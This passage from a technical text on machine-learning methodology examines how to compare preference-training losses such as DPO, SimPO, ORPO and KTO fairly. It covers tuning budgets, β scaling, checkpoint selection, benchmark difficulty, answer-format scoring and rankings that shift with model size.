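| Preference pairs | Identical, including any filtering and the maximum answer length |
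| Reference model | The same frozen checkpoint for every loss that uses one |
| Learning rate and β, plus any γ, λ or α | A separate search for each method, with the same number of settings |
| Epochs | Equal, or part of the search |
| Length normalisation | A clear statement for every loss, and a matched baseline if only the new method normalises |
| Compute | Figures for the search as well as the final runs |
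| Checkpoint selection | One rule for all methods, which doesn't use the test set |

Methods trained for the same number of epochs can still get different amounts of training. If SFT and DPO use the same chosen answers, one epoch of each goes through every chosen answer twice, while one epoch of a one-stage loss such as ORPO goes through it once. If a forward pass over one answer takes 1 unit of compute, as before, SFT-then-DPO takes 3 + 8 = 11 units per pair. ORPO takes 6 units for one epoch and 12 for two. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained their one-stage methods for up to two epochs to keep the budgets similar.

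Length normalisation usually arrives together with other changes, such as SimPO's margin γ and its lack of a reference model. To separate them, Ahrabian and colleagues tested LN-DPO, which keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the answer's length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{n_w}h_w-\frac{\beta}{n_l}h_l\Big)$$

At each method's best setting, LN-DPO's answers were 15.9% shorter than DPO's, and SimPO's were 22.9% shorter. So normalisation alone could explain about two thirds of the shortening that someone comparing only SimPO with DPO would attribute to SimPO. The only other difference between LN-DPO and SimPO is the margin. SimPO uses the same γ for every pair, while LN-DPO in effect uses β times the reference model's per-token preference for the chosen answer.

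### Why the same β is not the same treatment

DPO's β multiplies a gap between summed log-ratios, while SimPO's multiplies a difference between averages per token. In IPO, the variant with a squared loss, β sets a target for the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(h_w-h_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Suppose the chosen and rejected answers both have 200 tokens, and the reference model gives them the same log-probability. Training then raises the chosen answer's average token log-probability by 0.05 and lowers the rejected answer's by 0.05. The gap between them is now 20 when summed over tokens and 0.1 when averaged. With β = 0.1, the term inside DPO's sigmoid is 2, and the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. SimPO multiplies the averaged gap by β and gets 0.01, so its loss has barely changed. IPO's target is a summed gap of 5. The model has overshot it by 15, so the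 next update will shrink the gap. To match DPO's scale in this example, SimPO would need β = 20, which is DPO's value times the number of tokens.

The best values from Gorbatovski and colleagues' searches show the same thing. The first three columns are for models trained on UltraFeedback, and the last two are for models trained on pairs of mathematics solutions.

| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
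|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| SimPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |

SimPO's best β is between 100 and 400 times DPO's in every column of the table, about what the length argument predicts for answers of a few hundred tokens. DPO's usual default of 0.1 was best for the 7B model in mathematics, but on UltraFeedback the best values were 10 to 33 times smaller. ORPO's best β was in the tenths for chat and in the thousandths for mathematics, so no single default would have suited either method.

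The learning rate and β need to be tuned together. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted each run's quality against the ratio of learning rate to β, and for each method the relationship looked much the same at 3 and 8 billion parameters. Tuning either one while holding the other at a single fixed value can therefore miss the settings that work well altogether.

Giving different losses the same hyperparameter value can make a comparison unfair. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* ran all its methods in one framework, OXRL, with the same code and data, which removes many sources of unfairness. But it also gave SimPO the same β as DPO, 0.1, although the suggested β for SimPO is around 2 to 2.5. With this β and γ = 0.5, SimPO scored 38.67% on GSM8K using a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, while DPO scored 49.08%.

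These settings change SimPO's target for the average gap. The term inside the loss's sigmoid is β times that gap, minus γ, so it reaches zero when the gap equals γ/β, which is 5 here. At that point, the typical token of the chosen answer is about 150 times as probable as the typical token of the rejected one. Following the advice of SimPO's inventors, Gorbatovski and colleagues mostly used a γ/β of 0.5, which corresponds to a factor of only 1.6.

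With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a pair's weight in the gradient starts at about 0.62 and is still 0.5 when the average gap reaches 5. The loss therefore pushes on pairs that the model separated long ago almost as hard as on pairs it still gets wrong. That removes most of the weighting that made DPO work better than plain unlikelihood training. (A small β doesn't simply make training gentler, because the AdamW optimiser largely cancels any constant rescaling of the loss.)

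The paper argues that it used each variant's published defaults, as most practitioners would, and that tuning was unlikely to change its finding that no variant significantly beat DPO. Testing defaults is reasonable, but 0.1 is not a usual default for SimPO. The shared value may also have suited DPO unusually well, since DPO's best β was 0.1 in the mathematics experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B, while SimPO's was 20. Those experiments used a larger model and different pairs, so they don't show what SimPO would have scored at 1.5 billion parameters.

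Bad settings can't fully explain SimPO's weaker performance on smaller models, because at 7 billion parameters it had the same β and γ and came first, with 85.82% against DPO's 83.85%. Without a search at each size, we can't tell how much of that reversal comes from the loss and how much from a setting that hurts small models more.

### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues came close to the fair treatment in the table above. They ran SFT on UltraChat, a set of 207,865 instruction dialogues, and started every method from the resulting model. They then trained with each method for one epoch on the same 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs, using the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. Each loss had its own range of β values, and the four planned learning rates ran from 3×10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

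Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, did not fit this protocol because they were one-stage methods that included an SFT term and had no β. So the researchers first tested whether the SFT term belonged in the loss or in a separate stage. They used Llama 3.1 8B as the base model and UltraFeedback as the only dataset, with its chosen answers as the SFT data.

| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
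|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT-on-chosen | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO with SFT term | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| After SFT | ORPO with SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| After SFT | ORPO without SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Base | ASFT with SFT term | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| After SFT | ASFT with SFT term | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| After SFT | ASFT without SFT term | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Starting from the same SFT model, ORPO scores 24.1 on AlpacaEval 2 without its SFT term and 13.4 with it. DPO would have led the published version of ORPO by almost 9 points on this benchmark. Without the term, ORPO is slightly ahead of DPO there and slightly behind on Arena-Hard, and both differences are small relative to the uncertainty. Nearly all of DPO's apparent advantage came from the training stages, not from how the two losses compare answers.

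Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected in advance that the SFT term was redundant, and the algebra for ASFT shows why. Its preference part is $-\log\sigma(o_w)-\log\sigma(-o_l)$, where $o$ is the same log-odds as in ORPO. Applying the sigmoid to the log-odds gives back the average token probability $p$, so the preference part is

$$-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$$

The first term of the ASFT expression is already an NLL on the chosen answer, so adding a separate SFT term trains the model to imitate that answer through two terms. ORPO's preference part can't be split as cleanly, but the ASFT expression is an upper bound on it.

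The search for the one-stage versions, which started from the base model, covered 24 combinations of three learning rates, four values of λ (the weight on the preference part) and one or two epochs. The search for the versions without an SFT term covered only three learning rates. But one-stage ORPO did best at the highest learning rate and the largest λ tried (λ = 1), so a better setting may lie outside the grid, and 14.8 may understate what one-stage ORPO can do.

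The λ grid also limits what the experiment can show about supervised terms in general. In the DPO+SFT notation, removing the term means α = 0, and λ = 1 roughly corresponds to α = 1. The results include no weights between these, although the best weight for a supervised term in the chat experiment described earlier was 0.03.

The next step was to give ORPO and ASFT a β, which multiplies the log-odds inside the sigmoid. Their original versions correspond to β = 1. With the learning rate fixed at the best value for β = 1, tuning β added 3.46 points to ORPO's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.27 points to ASFT's. A paper that introduced "ASFT with temperature" and compared it with the original could have reported an 8-point improvement without any new idea about preferences.

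### What separated the losses after tuning

With all eight losses in the same framework, Gorbatovski and colleagues could test which differences still mattered. They distinguish pairwise from pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, such as DPO, depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's down separately, regardless of the gap between them. The remaining two losses, noise contrastive alignment (NCA) and APO-Zero, are also pointwise. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B and the number of settings searched for each method.

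| Loss | Type | Settings searched | AlpacaEval 2, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, mean of best three | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 |
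| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 |

The searches were less equal than the protocol specified. SimPO had a single learning rate at this size because its inventors had already tuned it on the same data and model scale. DPO and IPO skipped the lowest learning rate because their scores fell as the rate decreased. If anything, these exceptions strengthen the main result, since the pointwise losses had more settings to choose from and still scored about 5 points lower on average.

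Within the pairwise group, the order depends on how one summarises the search. ORPO leads on its best setting but comes last on the mean of its best three. A paper that reported only the best setting could truthfully have claimed that ORPO beats DPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Judging by the next-best settings, this lead seems to depend on one lucky or very particular configuration.

At 3 billion parameters, the average gap between pairwise and pointwise losses on AlpacaEval 2 was half a point. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. In mathematics, the two groups were close with Qwen 2.5 7B and further apart at 14B. Ordinary DPO had the highest average over six mathematics tests at both sizes, although it led ORPO by just 0.01 points at 14B.

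The most direct evidence comes from two additional scoring rules that the researchers took from other papers. They used each rule in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss, so that only the type of loss changed. With the 14B model, the pairwise version scored 31.6 and the pointwise version 29.2 for one rule, and 28.4 and 27.5 for the other. With the 7B model, both differences were about 0.3.

The explanation Gorbatovski and colleagues propose is that a pointwise loss uses some of a model's capacity to correct the overall level of scores for a prompt, and that this matters most when the task is neither too easy nor too hard for the model. For example, with the pointwise loss ASFT at β = 1, if the chosen answer's log-odds are 1 and the rejected answer's are −1, the loss pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal strength, 0.27 each. If both scores are 2 higher, at 3 and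 1, their order and gap are the same, but the loss pushes the chosen answer up with strength 0.05 and the rejected one down with strength 0.73, so most of the update lowers scores for that prompt. A pairwise loss gives the same push in both cases.

They tested the idea on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units, averaging 1,000 runs per configuration. When the artificial data had no prompt-wide bias, all the losses reached the same accuracy. When the data had such a bias, pairwise losses did clearly better in networks with three hidden units, but the difference disappeared in the larger networks. In the language models, pairwise training left more prompt-wide bias at 8 billion parameters, as predicted, but the pattern was mixed at 3 billion. These results fit the explanation reasonably well but don't establish it.

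A last experiment asked how much SFT the methods need. The researchers trained seven SFT models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat and ran every preference method from each, reusing the settings that had worked best with the full data. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 5–10% of the data was enough for most of the benefit, and that at about 10%, or some 21,000 dialogues, models reached at least 95% of their full-data score. Below 5%, DPO and IPO held up better than the rest. So two papers whose SFT stages used 50,000 and 200,000 dialogues may still be roughly comparable, but a method that starts from SFT is not comparable with one that starts from a base model. (This is one model and one chat benchmark, and teaching a model new skills might take far more SFT data.)

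Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test DPO+SFT, even in mathematics, where Pang and colleagues saw an added NLL term improve DPO by 11 points. The ORPO result is only weak evidence that a supervised term would hurt DPO, because ORPO has no reference model, its supervised term had a large weight, and the test was chat. DPO+SFT also falls outside their classification, because its DPO part is pairwise while the NLL term raises the chosen answer's probability regardless of the rejected one. The finding that no loss consistently beats tuned DPO therefore leaves open whether tuned DPO+SFT does.

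### How much a search adds by itself

Trying more settings raises the best score even when the methods are equally good. Suppose that the scores of different settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that each setting's score is independent of the others. The expected lead of the best setting over a single try is then:

| Settings tried | Expected lead over a single try (points) |
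|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 4.5 |

If a new loss and DPO are identical, a researcher who tries 24 settings of the new loss and one of DPO should still expect to report a gain of about 3.9 points. Many published improvements are smaller. In a real grid, the expected gain is somewhat smaller because neighbouring settings give similar scores, so 24 settings are equivalent to fewer independent tries.

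Part of this gain can be real. If the settings differ in quality, the best one will keep its advantage on new questions. If the scores differ only by chance, the advantage will disappear when someone repeats the run. When half the variance is real and half is chance, about 2 of the 3.9 points remain. Those 2 points are not evidence that the new loss is better, because a similar search would have improved the baseline as well.

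Methods with more hyperparameters tend to get larger searches. Ahrabian and colleagues tried five values of β for DPO. SimPO also has a margin, γ, so they tried four values of β with six of γ, or 24 combinations. Under the assumptions above, trying 24 settings instead of 5 gives an advantage of about 1.6 points.

They trained Phi-3 Medium, an open model from Microsoft, on SafeRLHF and tested it on prompts from another helpfulness and safety dataset, with a reward model as the judge. Despite its larger search, SimPO's best version barely beat DPO's, winning 51.1% of direct comparisons and losing 47.5%. The gap was wider between less successful settings. At each method's 75th percentile, DPO won only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO. They recommend starting with SimPO because a user with a small budget is more likely to find a good setting with it.

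That recommendation depends on the ranges the researchers searched. They varied DPO's β by a factor of 50, from 0.01 to 0.5, but SimPO's by a factor of only 2.5, from 1 to 2.5. A wider range contains more poor settings, and they report that many DPO runs learned little beyond the SFT model. DPO might have looked as robust as SimPO if they had searched a narrower range around 0.05, the value they found most dependable. Their ranges came partly from earlier papers, though, so the ranges reflect what a well-read user would try.

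For most users, the right question is still which method is likely to give the best result for a fixed number of tries. Anyone who has run a full grid of settings can answer it by taking the best score in every possible subset of a given size and averaging those best scores. Suppose method A scores 40, 44, 45 and 46 at its four settings, and method B scores 30, 41, 43 and 48 (invented numbers).

| Tries allowed | Expected best score, A | Expected best score, B |
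|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 45.2 |
| 3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

Method B has the higher peak, but A is the better choice for someone who can do only one run. Reporting this curve takes no additional training and prevents a single good setting from deciding the comparison.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, made equal budgets their main principle. They compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. After consulting the original authors, they picked three hyperparameters for each algorithm (the learning rate, the weight of a KL penalty, and one setting specific to the algorithm) and planned to try three values of each. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared the trained models' answers with the SFT model's.

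| Algorithm | Wins on Reddit TL;DR (%) | Wins on helpfulness and harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

REINFORCE is an older, simpler reinforcement learning method than PPO. DPO did well, but in an online version that collected new preferences during training, so the result can't support a claim about DPO on fixed pairs. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, too few to separate the leading methods.

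The study also shows that an equal number of tuning tries doesn't guarantee each algorithm an equal chance. The stated learning rates were 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. In the published list of best settings, which covers 16 algorithms on three tasks, the lowest rate is best in 33 of 48 cases. An even lower rate might therefore have helped many of these algorithms, some more than others. Nine other entries list a rate of 5×10⁻⁷, which is not among the stated values, so readers can't reconstruct exactly what tuning each algorithm received.

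β causes trouble here as well. The best setting for DPO on TL;DR had β = 0. In the standard DPO loss, that would make the loss a constant log 2, with no gradient and no learning. Spangher and colleagues describe their β as a weight for keeping the model close to the SFT model, so it must work differently from the one in the standard formula. Anyone who copied that value into an ordinary DPO trainer would get their starting model back.

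A sensible search gives each method the same number of runs but lets the ranges differ. It starts with a few widely spaced combinations of β and learning rate, then uses the remaining runs to test values near the best of them. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, the researchers extend that range, whether the method is new or a baseline. They should publish every setting with its score, including failed runs, because readers can't judge a tuning budget from the best configuration alone.

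### Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

Choosing among checkpoints saved during training is another form of tuning. Suppose a run produces ten checkpoints of equal quality, whose test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 1.5 points above the true value on average. If researchers report the highest score for their own method and the final checkpoint's score for DPO, selection alone gives their method an average advantage of about 1.5 points.

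Reporting the peak for both methods is better but still not fair, because some losses give smoother training curves than others. If the new method's checkpoints vary by 2 points and DPO's by 1, taking the peak adds an expected 3.1 points to the new method's score and 1.5 to DPO's, so the less stable method appears to win. A method that trains for longer and saves more checkpoints also gains an advantage. The peak score also comes from a checkpoint that nobody could have picked without seeing the test answers.

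Researchers can avoid tuning on the test set by choosing settings and checkpoints on a separate validation set and running the test once, on the chosen model. For GSM8K, they can hold back some of the training problems for validation. AlpacaEval 2 has no training set, so they can use held-out UltraFeedback prompts and score the answers with a reward model or judge. They can also pick a fixed rule before seeing any results, such as always taking the model at the end of the first epoch.

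The main studies in this section only partly follow these rules. Gorbatovski and colleagues' table lists each method's highest AlpacaEval 2 score from a search on that same benchmark, so these scores are probably all a little too high. This bias is unlikely to have produced the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses, since the pointwise losses had more chances to benefit from it. The 8B models also show the same division on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, with a different judge.

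Ahrabian and colleagues chose their SFT model by its performance on the test set. Since every method started from that model, the choice probably inflates all the scores and has less effect on their order. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the scores for two of the online methods at 1.5 billion parameters come from the end of the first epoch, although the standard run lasted three. The paper marks these scores, so readers can at least treat them separately.

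Spangher and colleagues filtered their runs by reward and by word overlap with reference summaries, then used a larger model to compute the final win rates. Separating selection from reporting is good practice, but the selection measure also has to detect failures. They warn that some models earned high rewards after collapsing into repetitive output. One of their examples of bad behaviour is a summary that repeats the fragment "increa" until it runs out of space. A person reading twenty answers from each candidate checkpoint would quickly catch this.

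## Choosing tasks and model sizes wide enough for the claim

Even with the right baselines and equal tuning, a comparison covers only the tests and models that the researchers chose. A single test can mislead if every method scores close to the maximum, the scoring rewards formatting, the questions closely resemble the training data, or a gain on the test comes with losses elsewhere. A single model size can also mislead, because the ranking of the methods can change with scale.

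### Tests that are too easy or too hard

On Reddit TL;DR, Gorbatovski and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's summaries of 500 posts with human-written ones. The 3-billion-parameter SFT model won 35.6% of the comparisons. After preference training, seven of the eight losses won between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT won 87.2%. The test clearly shows that preference training works, but it provides very little evidence about which loss is best, since the top seven are within 12 posts of each other.

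The Bradley-Terry model shows roughly how much an easy opponent can reduce the measured gap between two methods. Suppose a new method's summaries beat DPO's in 60% of direct comparisons, which would be a clear improvement. DPO wins 91.2% of the time against the human summaries, so the model predicts that the new method would win about 94%, a lead of less than 3 points. When a test is this easy, researchers can compare the two methods' answers directly or use a stronger opponent.

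The same losses differed much more in score after training on UltraFeedback. With the 8-billion-parameter model, their scores spanned more than 7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 8 on Arena-Hard. Their order also changed, with APO-Zero first on TL;DR and seventh on AlpacaEval 2, and ORPO the reverse. Anyone who had picked the loss with the best TL;DR score would have picked one of the weakest for chat. The models also differed in size, so the task may not explain the whole change.

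A test can also be too hard. At 3 billion parameters, the best Arena-Hard score of any loss was 6.8, and the SFT model scored 1.4. That range leaves little room for differences to show, so a near-tie on a test that is too easy or too hard is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

Before training the new method, researchers can check how difficult each test is by running only the starting model and tuned DPO on it. On a useful test, DPO scores clearly above the starting model and well below the maximum. Choosing the tests at this stage also prevents anyone from choosing them because the new method does well on them.

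### Tests that match the training data

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* has the clearest data on how far a ranking carries over from one test to others. In it, Xiaoyi Li implements 51 training methods in the OXRL framework. The main experiment compares eight of them on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All training used problems from GSM8K's training set, and the main test was GSM8K's test set. The whole project, including a separate comparison of twenty DPO versions, took about 240 training runs and only about 235 GPU-hours.

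Li also tested some of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH and on three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag (choosing plausible continuations of a text) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). In the table, KTO is a loss for training on single answers labelled good or bad, and SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Average of the three general tests (%) |
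|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.16 | | 59.30 |
| SGRPO | 58.00 | 26.58 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 27.04 | 59.08 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 26.64 | 59.44 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 26.50 | 59.24 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 26.72 | 59.01 |

The gap between the best and worst method is 19.3 points on GSM8K, 0.54 points on MATH and 0.47 points on the general tests. A large lead on GSM8K, which supplied the training data, did not mean a large lead on the other tests, even on MATH, which also tests mathematics. A paper that reported only the GSM8K results could have claimed that SGRPO produces much better reasoning than DPO.

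Li goes further and describes the MATH ranking as inverted, because SimPO rises from last to second and SGRPO falls from first to fourth. The data can't support that. The gap of 0.54 points is 27 questions out of 5,000, and a single score near 27% on a test of that length has a standard error of about 0.63 points. If five equally good models each answered a separate set of 5,000 questions, chance alone would spread their scores by about 1.5 points. These models all answered the same questions, which makes the expected spread smaller, but each was evaluated only once. The results show no detectable difference among the five models on MATH, so the order of their scores is not evidence that one is better than another.

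The figures also don't show that the methods are equal. If we treat the scores as independent, the figures are consistent with SFT leading DPO by two points on MATH and with DPO leading by one. Without a MATH score for the starting model, readers can't tell whether all five methods helped, all did harm, or none changed anything.

The 19.3-point spread on GSM8K also needs careful interpretation, because the top method is the only online one in the table and the lowest, SimPO, ran with an unsuitable β. SFT, KTO and DPO lie within 5.3 points of each other.

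Li concludes from the general tests that the choice of algorithm is irrelevant outside the training distribution. The evidence shows only that a short training run on grade-school mathematics left three multiple-choice scores where they were. Other training data can lower such scores much more, as the programming pairs did to the ARC-Challenge score in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments. These tests also measure only which of the given options the model assigns the highest probability, so a model could keep its score while its writing became repetitive or incoherent.

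A test that resembles the training data can also reward a shortcut. If the correct answer is the longer one in most training pairs, a model can do well on similar questions by writing at length, but it will fail when the longer answer is wrong. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) built such patterns into synthetic data in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They compared SFT, DPO and KTO on mathematics, instructions with constraints and questions about a document, with the misleading pattern at either 10% or 90% strength.

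The stronger pattern often, but not always, lowered accuracy. DPO and KTO held up relatively well in mathematics, while SFT did better on complex tasks that depend on a long context. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every situation. A researcher would have recommended preference training for its robustness after testing only mathematics, but SFT after testing only document questions.

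Their design is easy to copy on a small scale. If a dataset has an obvious surface pattern, such as longer chosen answers or a fixed opening phrase, researchers can build a test set where the pattern is absent or reversed. If a new method's lead over DPO disappears on that set, the method probably learned the pattern faster than DPO did, and the original lead is weak evidence of better answers.

### Scores that reward formatting

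A program that marks mathematics answers has to find the final number in the model's output. For GSM8K, the evaluation software Li used can do this in two ways. Strict scoring reads the number after the marker used at the end of GSM8K's own solutions. Flexible scoring takes the last number in the output. A model that solves the problem but leaves out the marker fails under strict scoring and passes under flexible scoring.

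Li published both scores for some of the models, and they lead to quite different conclusions:

| Model size | Training | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B | SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B | DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B | SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B | SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| 7B | DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B | IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B | KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7B | SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

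At 3 billion parameters, the starting model gave the right number for more than half the problems without using the marker. SFT raised the strict score by 7 points and lowered the flexible one by almost 19. With strict scoring, SFT and DPO appear to improve the model and only SimPO harms it. With flexible scoring, all three make it much worse. (Flexible scoring has its own weakness, since it marks a correct answer wrong if the model goes on to write another number. Someone would have to read a sample of outputs to learn how much of the fall is a real loss of ability.)

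At 7 billion parameters, SimPO ranks first under strict scoring but fourth of five under flexible scoring, where DPO leads. SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points higher than its flexible one. An output that stops straight after the marked number gets the same result under both rules, so the gap means that for at least 64 of the 1,319 problems, the marked number was right and a different number came later. The model had probably kept writing after it answered. Few users would call that good formatting, although Li takes the higher strict score as a sign that SimPO's formatting is exceptionally good.

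Papers on mathematics should therefore report both scores. If the two rules rank the methods the same way, formatting is unlikely to explain the result. If they don't, the paper can still claim that its method teaches the required format, which is useful when another program has to read the output, but it can't claim better reasoning. An easy baseline to add is the starting model with a clearer request for the format in its prompt, because a few words of instruction may recover most of what training appeared to add.

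Chat tests have a similar weakness, because judges may like headings, bullet points and long answers for their own sake, and DPO can greatly increase a model's use of them. A comparison on chat should at least report average answer length next to the win rate.

### Rankings that change with model size

The most striking claim in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* is that the ranking of methods reverses between small and large models. These are the strict GSM8K scores at all four sizes:

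| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | | |

SimPO ranks last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. SFT is the best offline method at 1.5 billion and the worst at 7 billion, where it barely improves on the starting model. Several other things changed along with size or differed between the methods, so the loss functions may not be the only cause of these reversals. If they were, researchers could learn almost nothing about large models from experiments on small ones.

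Formatting is one of them. Every method in the table scores lower at 3 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, mostly because of missing markers. Between 3 and 7 billion parameters, DPO's strict score rises by about 69 points, while its flexible score rises by 42. SimPO's move to first place disappears under flexible scoring, as the previous table showed.

The training data also differed. SFT used the worked solutions that come with GSM8K, while the preference pairs came from a model's own attempts at the problems. So comparing SFT with the preference methods also compares two sets of answers. A small model that gets 31% of problems right can learn a lot from the supplied solutions. A larger model that already gets 76% right may write better solutions than the supplied ones, in which case imitating the supplied ones would help little, as Geng and colleagues' SFT results suggest. To separate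 the effect of the loss from that of the data, the study would need an SFT-on-chosen baseline.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, Li also switched from full fine-tuning to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways. SFT scored 18.4% with full fine-tuning and 18.0% with LoRA, DPO scored 14.4% and 16.0%, and SimPO scored 6.9% with both. Li attributes the reversal to scale rather than LoRA.

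This control is sensible but weak. The 3-billion-parameter scores mostly measure whether the model writes the marker, so they might not reveal other differences. Full fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters would settle the matter, but it was too demanding for the available hardware. LoRA also usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and the study used 10⁻⁶ for both, so the 7-billion-parameter SFT run may have trained too little.

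One reversal remains under flexible scoring. SFT leads the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with 55.6%, but comes last at 7 billion. The cause could be model size, the supplied solutions, LoRA or some mixture of these. Li's practical advice from the study, to check a method at the model size people will use, holds whichever explanation is right.

Other studies also find that size matters, without such a neat reversal. Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of pairwise and pointwise losses is one example. The detailed results in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* go up to 70 billion. These are the accuracies on one of the instruction tasks, with the misleading pattern at 90%:

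| Llama model | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | KTO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 33.8 | 35.8 | 45.0 |
| 8B | 33.4 | 37.2 | 33.0 |
| 70B | 31.4 | 38.2 | 41.6 |

KTO ranks first at 3 billion parameters, last at 8 billion and first at 70 billion. Testing only the two smaller models would have suggested that KTO gets worse with scale, and testing only the two larger ones that it gets better. The most likely explanation is that results vary a lot between runs. Two sizes aren't enough to distinguish a trend from this variation, so a claim about scale needs at least three, preferably with repeated runs at each.

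Averaging over sizes doesn't solve the problem either, because one model can account for most of the average. On another instruction task in the same study, with the pattern at 10%, DPO averaged 11.9%, KTO 0.2% and SFT zero. DPO's average came almost entirely from the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 34.0%. The 8-billion and 70-billion models scored 1.3% and 0.3% with DPO, and both failed under every method.

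### Losses outside the main test

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 13 benchmarks, using 7-billion-parameter Mistral models and the same β for every method. In one of their three set-ups, they started from an instruction-tuned Mistral model. They ran SFT on UltraChat dialogues and each preference method on UltraFeedback pairs. The table below shows results on five of the benchmarks, with their plain average in the last column. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects, TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions, and OpenBookQA and BoolQ test question answering.

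| Training | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | BoolQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 37.7 | 61.0 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 86.0 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 33.6 | 61.6 | 68.2 | 49.2 | 85.2 | 59.6 |
| IPO | 38.1 | 60.7 | 67.0 | 48.2 | 85.9 | 60.0 |
| KTO | 38.3 | 61.7 | 67.0 | 49.4 | 86.2 | 60.5 |
| CPO | 38.5 | 60.5 | 63.9 | 46.8 | 85.0 | 58.9 |

DPO scores 18.8 points higher than SFT on TruthfulQA and 4.1 points lower on GSM8K. A paper on truthfulness and a paper on mathematics could therefore recommend different methods from this same experiment. DPO's average is 3 points higher than SFT's, but TruthfulQA accounts for all of that lead. Over the other four tests, DPO averages 57.4 and SFT 58.3.

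Even the TruthfulQA result is ambiguous, because the table has no row for the instruction-tuned model before this extra training. DPO may have made the model more truthful, or SFT on UltraChat may have made it less truthful. When Saeidi and colleagues ran DPO on a model after SFT, its TruthfulQA score rose only from 43.7 to 44.8.

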